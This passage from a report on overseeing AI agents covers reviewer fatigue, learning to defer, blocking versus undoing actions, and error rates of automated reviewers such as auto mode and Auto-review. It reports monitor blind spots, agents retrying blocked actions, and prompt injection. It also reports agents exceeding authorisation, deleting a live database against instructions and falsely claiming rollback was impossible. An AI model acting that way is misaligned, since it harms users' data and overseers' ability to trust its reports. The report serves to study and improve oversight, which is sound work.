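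Fixed rules score the clear cases from 0 to 100, and Haiku, a small Anthropic model, scores the rest. The system allows actions that score below a threshold and escalates the others to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer makes no mistakes during the first C reviews. After that, its reliability falls by 2 percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%, where it stays. If C is 25, reliability reaches 20% at the 65th review, and about half of the reviews happen at 20% reliability if the system escalates everything.

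The simulation tries different thresholds and counts the dangerous actions that get through, whether the monitor allowed them or the reviewer missed them.

| Reviews before fatigue begins (C) | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through with full escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
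| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything is the worse policy in all three cases. With C = 25, it lets through about 47 of the 83 dangerous actions, compared with about 35 at the safest setting. The paper's cost calculation, which leaves out fatigue, leads to the opposite advice, to escalate almost everything. More reviewer capacity helps far more than a better threshold. With the best threshold in each case, going from 10 fresh reviews to 50 cuts the share of dangerous actions that get through from 56% to 22%.

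A stronger monitor made only a modest difference. The error rate among allowed actions, averaged over all the shares of actions that a monitor might allow, was about 35% for Sonnet, a larger Anthropic model, and 37% for Haiku. Sonnet could safely allow a few actions, while the best policy for Haiku was to escalate them all. The paper cautions that a gap this small may be no larger than the disagreement over which actions are risky.

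The safest escalation rates, 64% to 72%, also reflect the test set's unusually high share of dangerous actions. At a company whose agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, escalating 64% would mean 640,000 daily reviews. Escalating every action would have been safest if the simulated reviewer had checked the riskiest ones first, because even a reviewer at the 20% floor catches some dangerous actions that would otherwise go unreviewed.

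*Oversight Has a Capacity* describes all this as "simulated, not measured". It says the peak follows directly from the assumed fatigue, and proposes a study of real reviewers to replace the assumption. It adds that real people make mistakes even when fresh, so the true share of dangerous actions getting through would probably be higher. Unlike the invented example, the simulation uses a real monitor's scores, but it provides no evidence that people tire at the rate it assumes.

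### Learning which cases to hand over

The tiring reviewer in that simulation comes from research on learning to defer, in which a model learns both to make a decision and to recognise which cases to hand to a person. Older methods handed over a case whenever the model was unsure. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, argued that this ignores the person's own weaknesses. If a model is unsure about a rare type of skin cancer but the doctor is even worse at spotting it, the model should decide. In its basic form, the rule is to hand over a case when

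chance that the person is right on this case > chance that the model is right on this case

Madras and colleagues proved that the older approach is a special case of learning to defer, in which the person's expected error is the same for every decision. They simulated decision-makers who were accurate, biased or inconsistent, and found that learning to defer could make the combined decisions more accurate and fairer. For agents, the rule would favour asking the user about the ambiguous branch deletion but might favour leaving a long, disguised command to the monitor.

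The basic rule doesn't limit workload, so an analyst who was better than the model and every colleague would get every case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) adds a maximum number of cases per person. Its system estimates how likely each analyst is to judge each case correctly, giving more weight to more serious mistakes, then assigns a whole batch at once within everyone's limits.

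Alves and colleagues tested their system on a million synthetic bank-account applications, of which 1.1% were fraudulent, with nine simulated analysts reviewing the alerts. Across six combinations of alert rate and error cost, the system reduced the cost of wrong decisions by an average of 8.4%, a useful but modest gain. This result assumes that analysts review their last case of the day as carefully as their first. Alves and colleagues also warn against training the model to specialise in the cases it keeps. Such a model will be weakest on the cases it usually hands over, which it may have to decide itself when staff are away.

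*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models a person whose accuracy changes with workload. The simulated person improves during a short warm-up and then gets worse with each case, first slowly, then quickly, before levelling off. Handing over a case now therefore makes the person less reliable later. The system learns to hand over cases where the person's help outweighs that later loss of accuracy, while staying within a set limit on human work.

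On four sets of images, the method's accuracy, averaged over different splits of work between model and person, was 0.9 to 3.0 points higher than that of the best rival that assumed the person's accuracy stayed constant. When each method had trained on the fatigue pattern being tested, the lead was 5.0 points for a person who tired rapidly and 0.8 for one who stayed above 80% accuracy throughout. The people were simulated, didn't recover during a session and found every case equally tiring. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that harder cases probably tire people more, and in agent monitoring those may be the cases that the system escalates.

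A system can also track a reviewer's recent results. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) gave their model a record of whether the person had been right on earlier cases. They took their accuracy curves from people who had labelled small photographs. Some of these people became less accurate by more than 10 points between the two halves of a session, even though they had passed the attention checks. When the researchers replayed three labellers' real answers, the system was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points more accurate than one that ignored time. With only 200 answers from each labeller, they couldn't distinguish the 0.8-point gain from chance.

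Most of the improvement came from learning each labeller's usual pattern over time. In the simulated tests, withholding all feedback on correctness reduced performance by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when labellers departed from their usual pattern. But the system learns about a person only from the cases it hands over, so if it stops sending cases to a tired reviewer, it can't detect when the reviewer has recovered. The method also requires the right answers, which are often unclear for agent actions.

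### Explicit limits on reviewer load

An operator can limit reviewers' load without training any such system. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a framework prepared for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, risk tier and period. If the load exceeds that maximum, the operator must slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. These measures reduce the flow of flags or add capacity to review them, so the operator doesn't have to choose between approving unread requests and denying them all.

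If every flagged agent has to wait for review, the agents slow down automatically when reviewers are overloaded. A waiting agent raises no new flags, so the queue can't grow longer than the number of agents, but more agents sit idle. If agents continue while people review their actions, the backlog can grow indefinitely unless someone sets a limit.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* doesn't specify how many reviews are too many. It lists signs for operators to watch: the age of the queue, approvals per hour, time spent on each request, and how often the system escalates or reviewers overrule it. None of these measures the hit rate. A reviewer who goes from five minutes per request to one may have become more skilled or may have stopped reading. To measure the hit rate, the framework relies on planted errors and comparisons between verdicts reached under normal load and verdicts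 reached with ample time. It also recommends keeping some decisions for people even when automation could make them, so that reviewers maintain their skills. A limit on reviews chosen only to catch the most harm today would not account for that benefit.

### Replacing the assumed fatigue curve

The main objection to all these models of tired reviewers is that their fatigue curves were either chosen by hand or borrowed from other work. There is good evidence that people can get worse over a long session, but safety peaks only if they get worse fast enough to outweigh the benefit of reviewing more harmful actions.

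Zhang and colleagues checked their simulation against a study of mammogram readers whose recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. Suppose the hit rate in the invented example started at 78% and fell at that pace, with the day's load affecting every review. The share of harm caught would peak at about 58%, near 130 flags, and would still be 55% at 200 flags. Too much review would then mainly waste money, whereas under the steeper curve it lets through a large amount of harm.

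To measure the curve for people who review agents' actions, an operator could randomly assign them different daily loads and plant known harmful actions at different points in the day. Random assignment matters because busy days may also bring unusual actions, and managers may give faster reviewers more work. The study should count wrong refusals as well as misses, because fatigue can also increase false alarms. In a study that Mou and colleagues cite, the share of normal cases that radiologists correctly cleared fell from about 83% to 72% during a morning.

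Such a study would need roughly 220 planted actions at each load to detect a fall in the hit rate from 78% to 66%, using the usual standards of 80% power and 5% significance. If one flag in fifty is a plant, that means about 11,000 flags at each load, or more than 900 hours of review at five minutes each. Planting a larger share would reduce the review time but make harm look more common than it is, which may keep reviewers more alert than usual.

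The most useful comparison would be between the first 20 flags of a light day and the first 20 of a heavy one. If reviewers do equally well on both, fatigue comes from the work already done, and putting the riskiest flags first would get them reviewed before reviewers tire. If reviewers do worse at the start of a heavy day, changing the order won't be enough, and the operator needs to cap the load.

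## Stopping an action first, or reviewing and undoing it later

Later review makes it easier to handle the riskiest flags first, but a harmful action has already run by the time anyone judges it. The benefit therefore depends on how much of the harm can still be undone.

### What each choice costs

Suppose the same monitor could judge each action either before it runs or afterwards. As before, b is the base rate, r the recall, e the false-positive rate and H the loss from a harmful action that nobody stops. The operator avoids all of H if the monitor catches a harmful action before it runs, but only H − L(T) if it catches the action afterwards. T is the time between the action and its repair, and L(T) is the loss that is permanent by then, including the cost of the repair.

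Averaged over all actions, blocking therefore saves b × r × L(T) more per action than later review. But every action has to wait for a verdict, at a cost of w, and a wrong block costs D more than a wrong flag on finished work, because it stops a legitimate task. Blocking is cheaper when

b × r × L(T) > w + (1 − b) × e × D

In an invented example, a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, the base rate of harm is 1 in 10,000, recall is 80%, the false-positive rate is 0.4%, w is $0.001 and D is $1. Blocking costs an extra $5,000 a day, about $1,000 in waiting and $4,000 in wrong blocks. It stops 80 harmful actions a day, so to break even, L(T), the saving from stopping one early rather than catching it later, has to be about $62. That figure rises to about $625 if harm is ten times rarer, or to about $1,300 if each check costs 10 cents of a waiting developer's time.

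H doesn't appear in the condition. At these values, if someone can fully reverse an action for $20, later review is cheaper even when the action could cost $50,000. Blocking is cheaper for an action that does $100 of permanent damage within a second.

The table applies the model to three harmful actions, again with invented losses.

| Harmful action | L(T) after 1 minute | L(T) after 1 hour | L(T) after 1 day |
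|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong edit to a file under version control | $5 | $13 | $197 |
| Deletion of a live database with a nightly backup | $2,017 | $3,000 | $26,000 |
| Email of customer data to the wrong person | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

Version control keeps earlier copies of a file, so reversing the edit costs only $5 of someone's time. The loss grows by $8 an hour as colleagues build on the bad version, and it passes $62 after about seven hours. Later review is cheaper for such edits if someone finds and repairs them within a working day.

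Deleting the database loses everything customers entered since the previous night's backup, which costs $2,000 at once, and each hour without the database costs another $1,000. Blocking is cheaper even if a reviewer notices the deletion immediately. For the email, the speed of later review makes no difference in the model, though an early warning might help the customers protect themselves. An operator should calculate the break-even figure separately for each class of action, because edits, deletions and emails are unlikely to have the same base rate or false-positive rate.

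### What later review can see

Before an action runs, a monitor has the user's request, the steps so far and the proposed command. Afterwards it also has the result and what the agent did next. Patil, Zhang and colleagues argued in *GoEX* (2024) that people often find it much easier to judge the outcome of an agent's action than the code before it runs.

If later review has a recall of s rather than r, the left side of the condition becomes b × (r × H − s × (H − L(T))). For serious harms the costs on the right side hardly matter, and blocking is cheaper when

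L(T) / H > 1 − r / s

If blocking catches 60% of harmful actions and later review catches 80%, blocking is worthwhile only when at least a quarter of the harm would become permanent. For a $5,000 harm, the break-even loss rises from $62 to about $1,300.

*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much more unsafe behavior models catch when they see the complete record. Language models judged records of agents that had gone wrong without any attacker, for example by booking a hotel when the user had only asked for a comparison. Some records were complete, and others stopped just after the first risky action. The published scores for Claude Sonnet 4.6 imply that it flagged about 88% of the unsafe complete records but only 40% of the unsafe shortened ones.

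Part of that drop came from the model flagging less overall, since its false-positive rate also fell, from about 24% to 7%. But the model also got worse at telling unsafe records from safe ones. The average of the share of unsafe records it flagged and the share of safe records it passed fell from 82% to 67%. Besides showing results, the complete records had the advantage that some contained two or three risky steps, which gave the model several chances to detect one.

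A blocking monitor sees only the steps an agent has taken so far, but it can use them to predict violations. *SafetyDrift* (2026) describes a monitor that estimates, from the kinds of steps taken, how likely the session is to end in a violation. It detected 36 of 38 violations, usually three or four steps ahead, and wrongly flagged 4 of 34 safe sessions. A monitor that searched each step for dangerous patterns detected 17 of the 38, often too late. Giving a language model the trajectory didn't help, because it then judged both safe and unsafe sessions to be riskier.

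A monitor can also have high recall over whole sessions and still raise alerts at the wrong time. *StepShield* (Felicia and Sasindran, 2026) tested a set of 847 pattern-matching rules on records of coding agents. The rules had a recall of 86%, but more than three-quarters of their alerts came before the agent had done anything wrong. In the sessions they detected, the alert came soon after the violation about as often as it would have with random timing. If the rules had been used to block actions, most of their alerts would have stopped harmless steps.

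Later review can miss harm that lies outside what the reviewer checks. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely watched their agents at work and relied on checking the final output, which may not show that an agent deleted a file elsewhere on the computer. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 68% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks where the report showed how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had happened. Most users noticed the harm at once, but about 10% noticed only later and 8% were still unaware of it when someone else reported it.

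Waiting can also prevent unnecessary interruptions. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors that agents made on websites and in desktop programs, such as typing into the wrong field. The agents corrected 725 of them without help, often within a few steps. A monitor that stopped every agent at its first error would have interrupted many that were about to recover. Most such errors do little harm, though, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

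An operator can use both a blocking monitor and later review. Suppose a $5,000 harm is fully reversible and later review catches 80% of cases, leaving an expected loss of $1,000 per harmful action. Adding a blocking monitor that catches 60% of harmful actions would cut this to $400 if the two monitors' misses were independent. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, that saves 6 cents per action, while delays and wrong blocks cost about half a cent. If the blocking monitor caught only cases that later review would have caught, it would save nothing. Whether to add blocking for reversible actions therefore depends largely on how much the two monitors' misses overlap.

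### Designs between blocking and later review

A timed hold lets the agent continue but delays the effect of its action for a fixed period, during which a reviewer can cancel it. Some email services use such a hold to let people undo a sent message. If the verdict arrives in time, no loss becomes permanent, so the hold must be long enough for reviewers to work through their queue. If verdicts take 30 minutes on average, about 14% take more than an hour and 2% take more than two in the simple queueing model. Someone must also decide whether an action goes ahead or lapses if the hold ends without a verdict. Holds work for actions such as sending a newsletter, but not for a step whose result the agent needs immediately.

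A hold can also last until the rest of the task is complete. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. The system makes the reservations at once, because it can cancel them, but holds the email and tells the agent it is queued. If the flight booking fails, the system cancels the reservations and discards the email. In a test with 1,000 emails, it released all 500 valid ones and none of the 500 invalid ones. This shows that the gate works when someone has correctly labelled emails as irreversible. The system does not judge whether a message is appropriate, but the operator can add a separate check for that before release.

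Staging applies the same idea to an agent's changes. The agent works on what looks like the real set of files, but the original files don't change until a user approves. Zhong and colleagues built a staging file system, YoloFS, which also lists the files each command changed and lets the agent return to an earlier snapshot. They tested it on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. In one, for example, a formatting tool deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and undid the damage in 8.

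In the other three tasks the agent accepted the damage, but the changes still needed the user's approval. One script copied a project's source code to another folder and then deleted the original, and the agent took this for a normal part of the job. No users took part in the test, so it doesn't show how many would have rejected these changes. The projects were also tiny, at 10 to 41 lines of code, and a harmful deletion is harder to spot among several hundred changed files.

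On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed 0.4 decisions from the user per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, at about the same success rate. It slowed file reads and writes by no more than about 2%. Staging can't protect a secret that the agent only reads, because nobody can undo the read, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files and leaves everything else for later review.

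*Cordon* (2026) sets out a similar rule for a whole group of actions. The system commits the group only if it passes validation, its outside effects are still on hold, and someone can undo the local changes. Once the outside effects are released, they can only be audited and compensated for. Approval also has to control whether an action runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that an advisory review can record a rejection without stopping the action.

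OpenAI's trajectory monitor can pause a session, and the faster it reacts, the more harm it can prevent. *Cadence* (2026) discusses a system that inspects coding agents at fixed intervals while they continue to work, and points out that a serious mistake can become unrecoverable before the inspection ends.

Sampled review takes the least work and prevents the least harm. If people check a random 1% of unflagged actions, they have a 1% chance of seeing a harmful action that happens once, and a 99% chance of seeing at least one instance of a harmful action that an agent repeats 500 times. Sampling can therefore catch a repeated harmful action before it has gone on for long, but it offers almost no protection against a single deletion.

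### Compensation and rollback

Database researchers studied how to undo completed work decades before language models. In *Sagas* (1987), Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed dividing a long transaction into shorter steps and giving each one a compensating action. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order. For a trip booked as a flight, then a hotel, then a car, it would cancel the car first, then the hotel, then the flight.

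*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) explains that a compensating action is a separate operation that needs its own permissions, can fail, and may not reverse every outside consequence of the original action. For example, if an agent cancels a hotel booking, the hotel may keep a cancellation fee.

*GoEX* was an early attempt to use undo to supervise language-model agents. Patil and colleagues proposed letting an agent act and having a person check the result, with two safeguards. Where possible, the surrounding program lets the user undo the action. Otherwise, it limits the damage in advance, for example by letting the agent read emails but not send them. The researchers called this second safeguard damage confinement, and suggested that users might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but not let the agent use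 their bank account.

An agent's access often determines whether its actions can be undone. A program with full control of a file system or database can restore an earlier version. A program that only has access to an email account may have to prepare for an undo, for instance by saving a copy of each message before deleting it. Saving every version takes storage and computing time, so Patil and colleagues suggested grouping actions and saving the state only at certain points.

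Later systems differ in what they restore. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context, which a program can always cut back to an earlier point, from the outside world, which it can restore only in part. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the context and the agent's working environment together, and keeps a memory of the failed attempt for the agent to learn from. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) logs each file operation it makes with its own tools. It also saves a snapshot of each step in a hidden git repository, because other commands can change files too. *SagaLLM* (2025) applies compensating actions to groups of agents that plan together.

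Systems with rollback are still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other state over long periods, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

Most of the available measurements concern broken tools rather than harmful actions. Mohammadi and colleagues gave an agent 30 customer-service tasks and made each tool call 30% likely to fail, far more often than in normal use. Their system completed 17 tasks without leaving duplicates or half-finished changes behind. A method that returned to a saved checkpoint and replayed the work did essentially the same, completing 16. Six other methods, including saga-style compensation, each completed at most two.

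*Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) compared rollback with starting again and with continuing from the point of failure. Rollback returned the conversation and the tools to their state at the start of the interrupted turn. After failures late in a task, two versions of rollback completed 27 and 29 of 30 goals. The more energy-efficient version used on average 6.5% more energy per successful goal than the lowest-energy method for each kind of failure. Comparable versions of continuing and starting again used 15.2% and 18.7% more than the same baseline.

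These results suggest that rollback can take little effort when the system detects a failure immediately. Undoing a harmful action is harder when a reviewer finds it the next morning, because other people and programs may have used the result by then.

### Sorting actions by whether someone can undo them

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes of reversibility and applies them to 536 tools that agents can call, such as commands for editing files, sending messages or changing databases. An agent's approval system could treat each class differently.

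| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule | Tools in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | The agent may act | 333 |
| Restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state | The agent acts, then notifies the user | 31 |
| Compensable | A further action at a known, limited cost | The agent asks, or uses a budget that the user approved in advance | 18 |
| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | The agent asks every time | 39 |
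| Irreversible | Nothing will fully recover it | The agent never acts on its own | 115 |

An action counts as restorable only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, the user or agent can write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. More than half of the tools that change anything fell into the irreversible class. This figure counts kinds of tools, so it doesn't show how often agents use them.

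Sorting actions by reversibility didn't reduce the number of approval requests. In 1,209 recorded sessions where nothing was wrong, Waghmare and Sufi's rules would have made the agent ask 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 under a simple rule requiring approval before any change. In 29 sessions where an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible, the agent would have asked about that action in all of them under their rules and in 18 under the simple rule. All of the improvement came from treating visits to web pages as a possible way to leak data. Reversibility is therefore useful for deciding which actions to block, but these results are no reason to expect fewer prompts.

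### Where rollback fails

Disclosure is the clearest case of an action that may be impossible to undo. Changing a leaked password prevents further use of it, but a person who has read a customer's medical history can't be made to forget it. Of the incidents and demonstrated attacks in Zhong and colleagues' collection, 17% involved leaked secrets. Where a report showed whether recovery was possible, 40% of cases were at least partly unrecoverable, 29% took substantial effort to reverse and 31% were easy to reverse. People are probably more likely to publish a disaster than a mistake they fixed quickly, so the share of unrecoverable mistakes in ordinary use may be much lower.

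Undoing a payment or a message depends on somebody else's system. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) notes that when an agent triggers a payment by mistake, there is little option beyond a compensating action. It proposes that outside services accept a label for each task and be able to reverse everything done under that label, which would require those services to change. Sometimes the operator doesn't know whether there is anything to undo. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) explains that if a payment service stops responding, the outcome stays unknown until the service offers a way to determine it, such as a status check.

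The same paper calls it "phantom compensation" when the system undoes an effect but an outside consequence remains. For example, an agent might book a flight to the wrong city and cancel it an hour later for a full refund. If a colleague booked a hotel there in the meantime, the system has reversed everything it recorded, but the colleague still has the hotel booking.

Restoring the state before a bad change can also destroy work done since. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, made a later legitimate edit, and then tried to undo the agent's change. Restoring the earlier version of the file erased the later edit every time. A method that merged the versions removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, it left the decision to a person.

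They found the same with a database. After an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it, deleting the table also deleted the row. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, so a check against that original state would have shown a perfect recovery. A test of rollback should therefore check both that the bad change is gone and that later work has survived.

Each of these failures becomes more likely with time, except disclosure, which is usually complete at once. L(T) therefore tends to grow, and the same edit can be left for later review in a private branch but not in a file that a hundred people share.

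### When nobody knows whether undo will work

The model assumes that the operator knows L(T), but L(T) can be unclear even after the harm. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He reported that the agent deleted his live database although he had told it to make no further changes. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked.

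The agent was wrong that the data could not be restored, and Lemkin could have rebuilt it by hand unnecessarily if he had believed it. Wrongly saying that data can be restored is worse, because an operator may then allow an action while relying on a backup that turns out to be useless. An agent's own account is poor evidence of whether an action can be undone. In 11% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, it gave a false account of events, including invented recovery steps. After the deletion, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation between the databases that agents use during development and the live ones, which makes it less important whether an agent's deletion can be undone.

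Whether an action is reversible can depend on small details. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored text in a plain text box and Safari didn't, while all three lost text in a more elaborate editor. In git, the documented way to undo a commit worked in an ordinary case but lost information when a merge was in progress.

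People can also disagree about the classes. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system suggested, he agreed with the original label for only 75 and rated 67 as harder to undo. Some of the disagreement comes from different assumptions, such as whether an outsider might have seen the change. Operators who rely on such labels should treat them as estimates.

The chance that undo fails raises the expected permanent loss. Suppose a harmful action costs $5,000 if undo fails and almost nothing if it works. With the earlier costs and equal recall, later review is cheaper only if undo works at least 98.75% of the time. The threshold is 87.5% for a $500 harm and about 99.9% for a $50,000 harm. If undo works 95% of the time, the expected loss on the $5,000 action is $250, about four times the break-even loss.

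Showing that undo works at least 98.75% of the time would take about 240 successful restorations in a row, by the same 3/n rule used for reviewed actions. Those trials should include later changes by other people and realistic delays, because restoring immediately after the action is the easiest case. The saved copies also have to be out of the agent's reach. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a database incident in which the same failure could affect both the data and its recovery copies, and Zhong and colleagues point out that git keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete.

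## Tests of automated reviewers on labelled actions

When an action may be impossible to undo, preventing harm depends on the monitor that judges it before it runs. Developers test such monitors on actions already labelled harmful or harmless. The 83% recall and 0.4% false-positive rate in the earlier examples come from tests of auto mode, a setting in Claude Code that replaces most of the user's approvals with an automated reviewer. Anthropic's launch announcement from March 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, states that the reviewer may allow a risky action when the user's intent is ambiguous or when the reviewer does not know enough about the systems the agent is working on. Independent researchers have since tested both situations.

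### How auto mode reviews an action

Many actions never reach the reviewer. Anthropic explains that the agent can read files and search text without review because these actions can't change anything. It can also edit files inside the project, since the user can check the edits through version control and reviewing each one would slow routine coding. The reviewer judges everything else, including terminal commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. It also checks work that one agent delegates to another, because the first agent's instruction looks like a request from the user in the second agent's record.

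A user's allow rules could let dangerous commands skip this review. Auto mode therefore ignores rules broad enough to permit almost anything, such as one that allows every Python command, and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a tool that tidies code.

The review has two stages, which both ran on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model at launch. The cautious first stage gives a yes-or-no answer without any reasoning. If it doesn't flag the action, the action runs. Only flagged actions go to the slower second stage, which receives the same material with a different final instruction, reasons through the case and gives the verdict. The system can reuse most of the first stage's processing because the rest of the input is identical.

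More than twenty rules describe what to block, such as destroying data, weakening security or changing other people's work. The reviewer must also treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user approves it. By default, the reviewer trusts only the repository the agent is working in. Anthropic lets organisations name other repositories, storage and web domains as trusted, so that the reviewer stops blocking routine internal work. Under these rules, it should block the agent from deleting the remote branches, because the user's request was too vague to authorise that.

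After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction not to work around the decision. It can then try a safer route until it reaches the limit of three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A wrong block therefore usually leads to one more attempt, whereas a wrong block that ended the session could waste hours of work.

### What the automated reviewer receives

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands and other operations the agent asks to run. Anthropic removes the agent's messages so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. It also removes tool results, because files and web pages can contain hostile instructions. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious content.

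Anthropic also tested the reviewer with other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request, perhaps because a longer record is harder to read and includes the agent's account of what it is doing. The reviewer had the fewest misses when it saw neither these nor the user's messages, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

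The drawback is that the reviewer can't check where the agent got its facts. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a list of the user's jobs or guessed it.

OpenAI says that Codex normally also gives its reviewer the agent's visible messages and the relevant tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can look up missing context with read-only checks, but rarely does. It can therefore verify more, but it also reads text that the agent or an outsider may have written to mislead it.

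### Error rates of the two stages

Anthropic tested auto mode on three sets of actions. The first came from its employees' everyday use of Claude Code. The second contained real overeager actions, in which the agent tried to help but did more than the user had authorised. The third contained synthetic attempts to send sensitive data outside the organisation.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
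|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Harmful actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage clears about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but also about 11% of its correct flags on overeager actions. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of each error. Suppose again that agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 100 are harmful, and that a wrong block costs $5. The second stage then avoids about 81,000 wrong blocks a day and lets through about 10 more harmful actions, so adding it reduces total costs if a harmful action costs less than about $39,000. On these figures, the first stage alone would be better for protecting a $50,000 database, but adding the second would be better for a $5,000 set of branches.

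However, the $5 figure is for a wrong block from which the agent recovers quickly. With the first stage alone, a session with 200 reviewed harmless actions would average 17 wrong blocks, close to the 20 at which Claude Code stops and asks the user. Each of those blocks would probably cost more than $5.

The 17% miss rate is uncertain because the sample is small. If it reflects 9 misses in 52 actions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. For the synthetic leaks, 57 misses in 1,000 give a narrower interval, from 4.4% to 7.3%. The 6.6% for the first stage doesn't correspond to a whole number of actions out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.

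The interval doesn't cover every source of error. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the set leaves out harm that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on these actions, and used its set of overeager actions to compare different inputs for the reviewer. A reviewer usually does better on cases that influenced its design than on new ones.

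In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history, and approval of one action doesn't cover the next similar one. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewriting the reviewer's instructions but found no version that did more good than harm.

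Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all permission checks, but concedes that it is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action.

### How errors add up over a session

A small error rate per action can become a large one over a long session. If each harmless action has a chance e of a wrong block, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong block in n reviewed actions is

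1 − (1 − e)^n

If a reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong block in a session is about 18% for 50 reviewed harmless actions, 55% for 200 and 98% for 1,000. A session with 200 such actions would have 0.8 wrong blocks on average.

The errors are unlikely to be independent. A reviewer that misunderstands a task may block several commands in a row for the same reason, so wrong blocks will cluster in fewer sessions than the formula predicts. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, included a block. If errors were independent and the error rate were 0.4%, false alarms alone would produce that figure in sessions averaging only about 26 reviewed actions. We therefore can't tell from the 10% figure how many of the blocks were correct.

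If the reviewer's errors were independent, they would almost never trigger the limit of three blocks in a row, because the chance of wrongly blocking any three given harmless actions is about 1 in 16 million. When the limit does stop a session, probably either the agent keeps trying to do something harmful or the reviewer keeps making the same mistake, and a person can help in both cases.

An agent that retries a harmful action after each block gives the reviewer more chances to miss it. If the reviewer had a 17% chance of missing each attempt and the attempts were independent, one would get through before the third block in about 43% of cases. If the reviewer always repeated its first verdict, the figure would stay at 17%. The instruction not to work around a block reduces the number of such attempts, and the limit on consecutive blocks ends them, but testing the reviewer once per action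 is still a poor measure of what a persistent agent could do.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, judges only an agent's requests to act outside its sandbox. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, Trębacz and colleagues counted 9,280 that ran inside the sandbox without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three, it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times for the same work.

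The reviewer ran GPT-5.4 at a low reasoning setting. In a sample from March 2026, it approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. If all those users were right, its false-positive rate was 0.9%. But a reviewer that approved everything would score 100% on this test. Users may also have approved some requests without reading them, in which case some of the reviewer's denials may have been correct.

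Trębacz and colleagues measured recall on other sets. The reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager cases, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. It also denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt injection cases in three categories of attack. In prompt injection, hostile instructions in a file or web page are meant to redirect the agent. Recall fell to 90.2% when the measure also included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because they weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. Some of these misses may therefore reflect disagreement over the labels.

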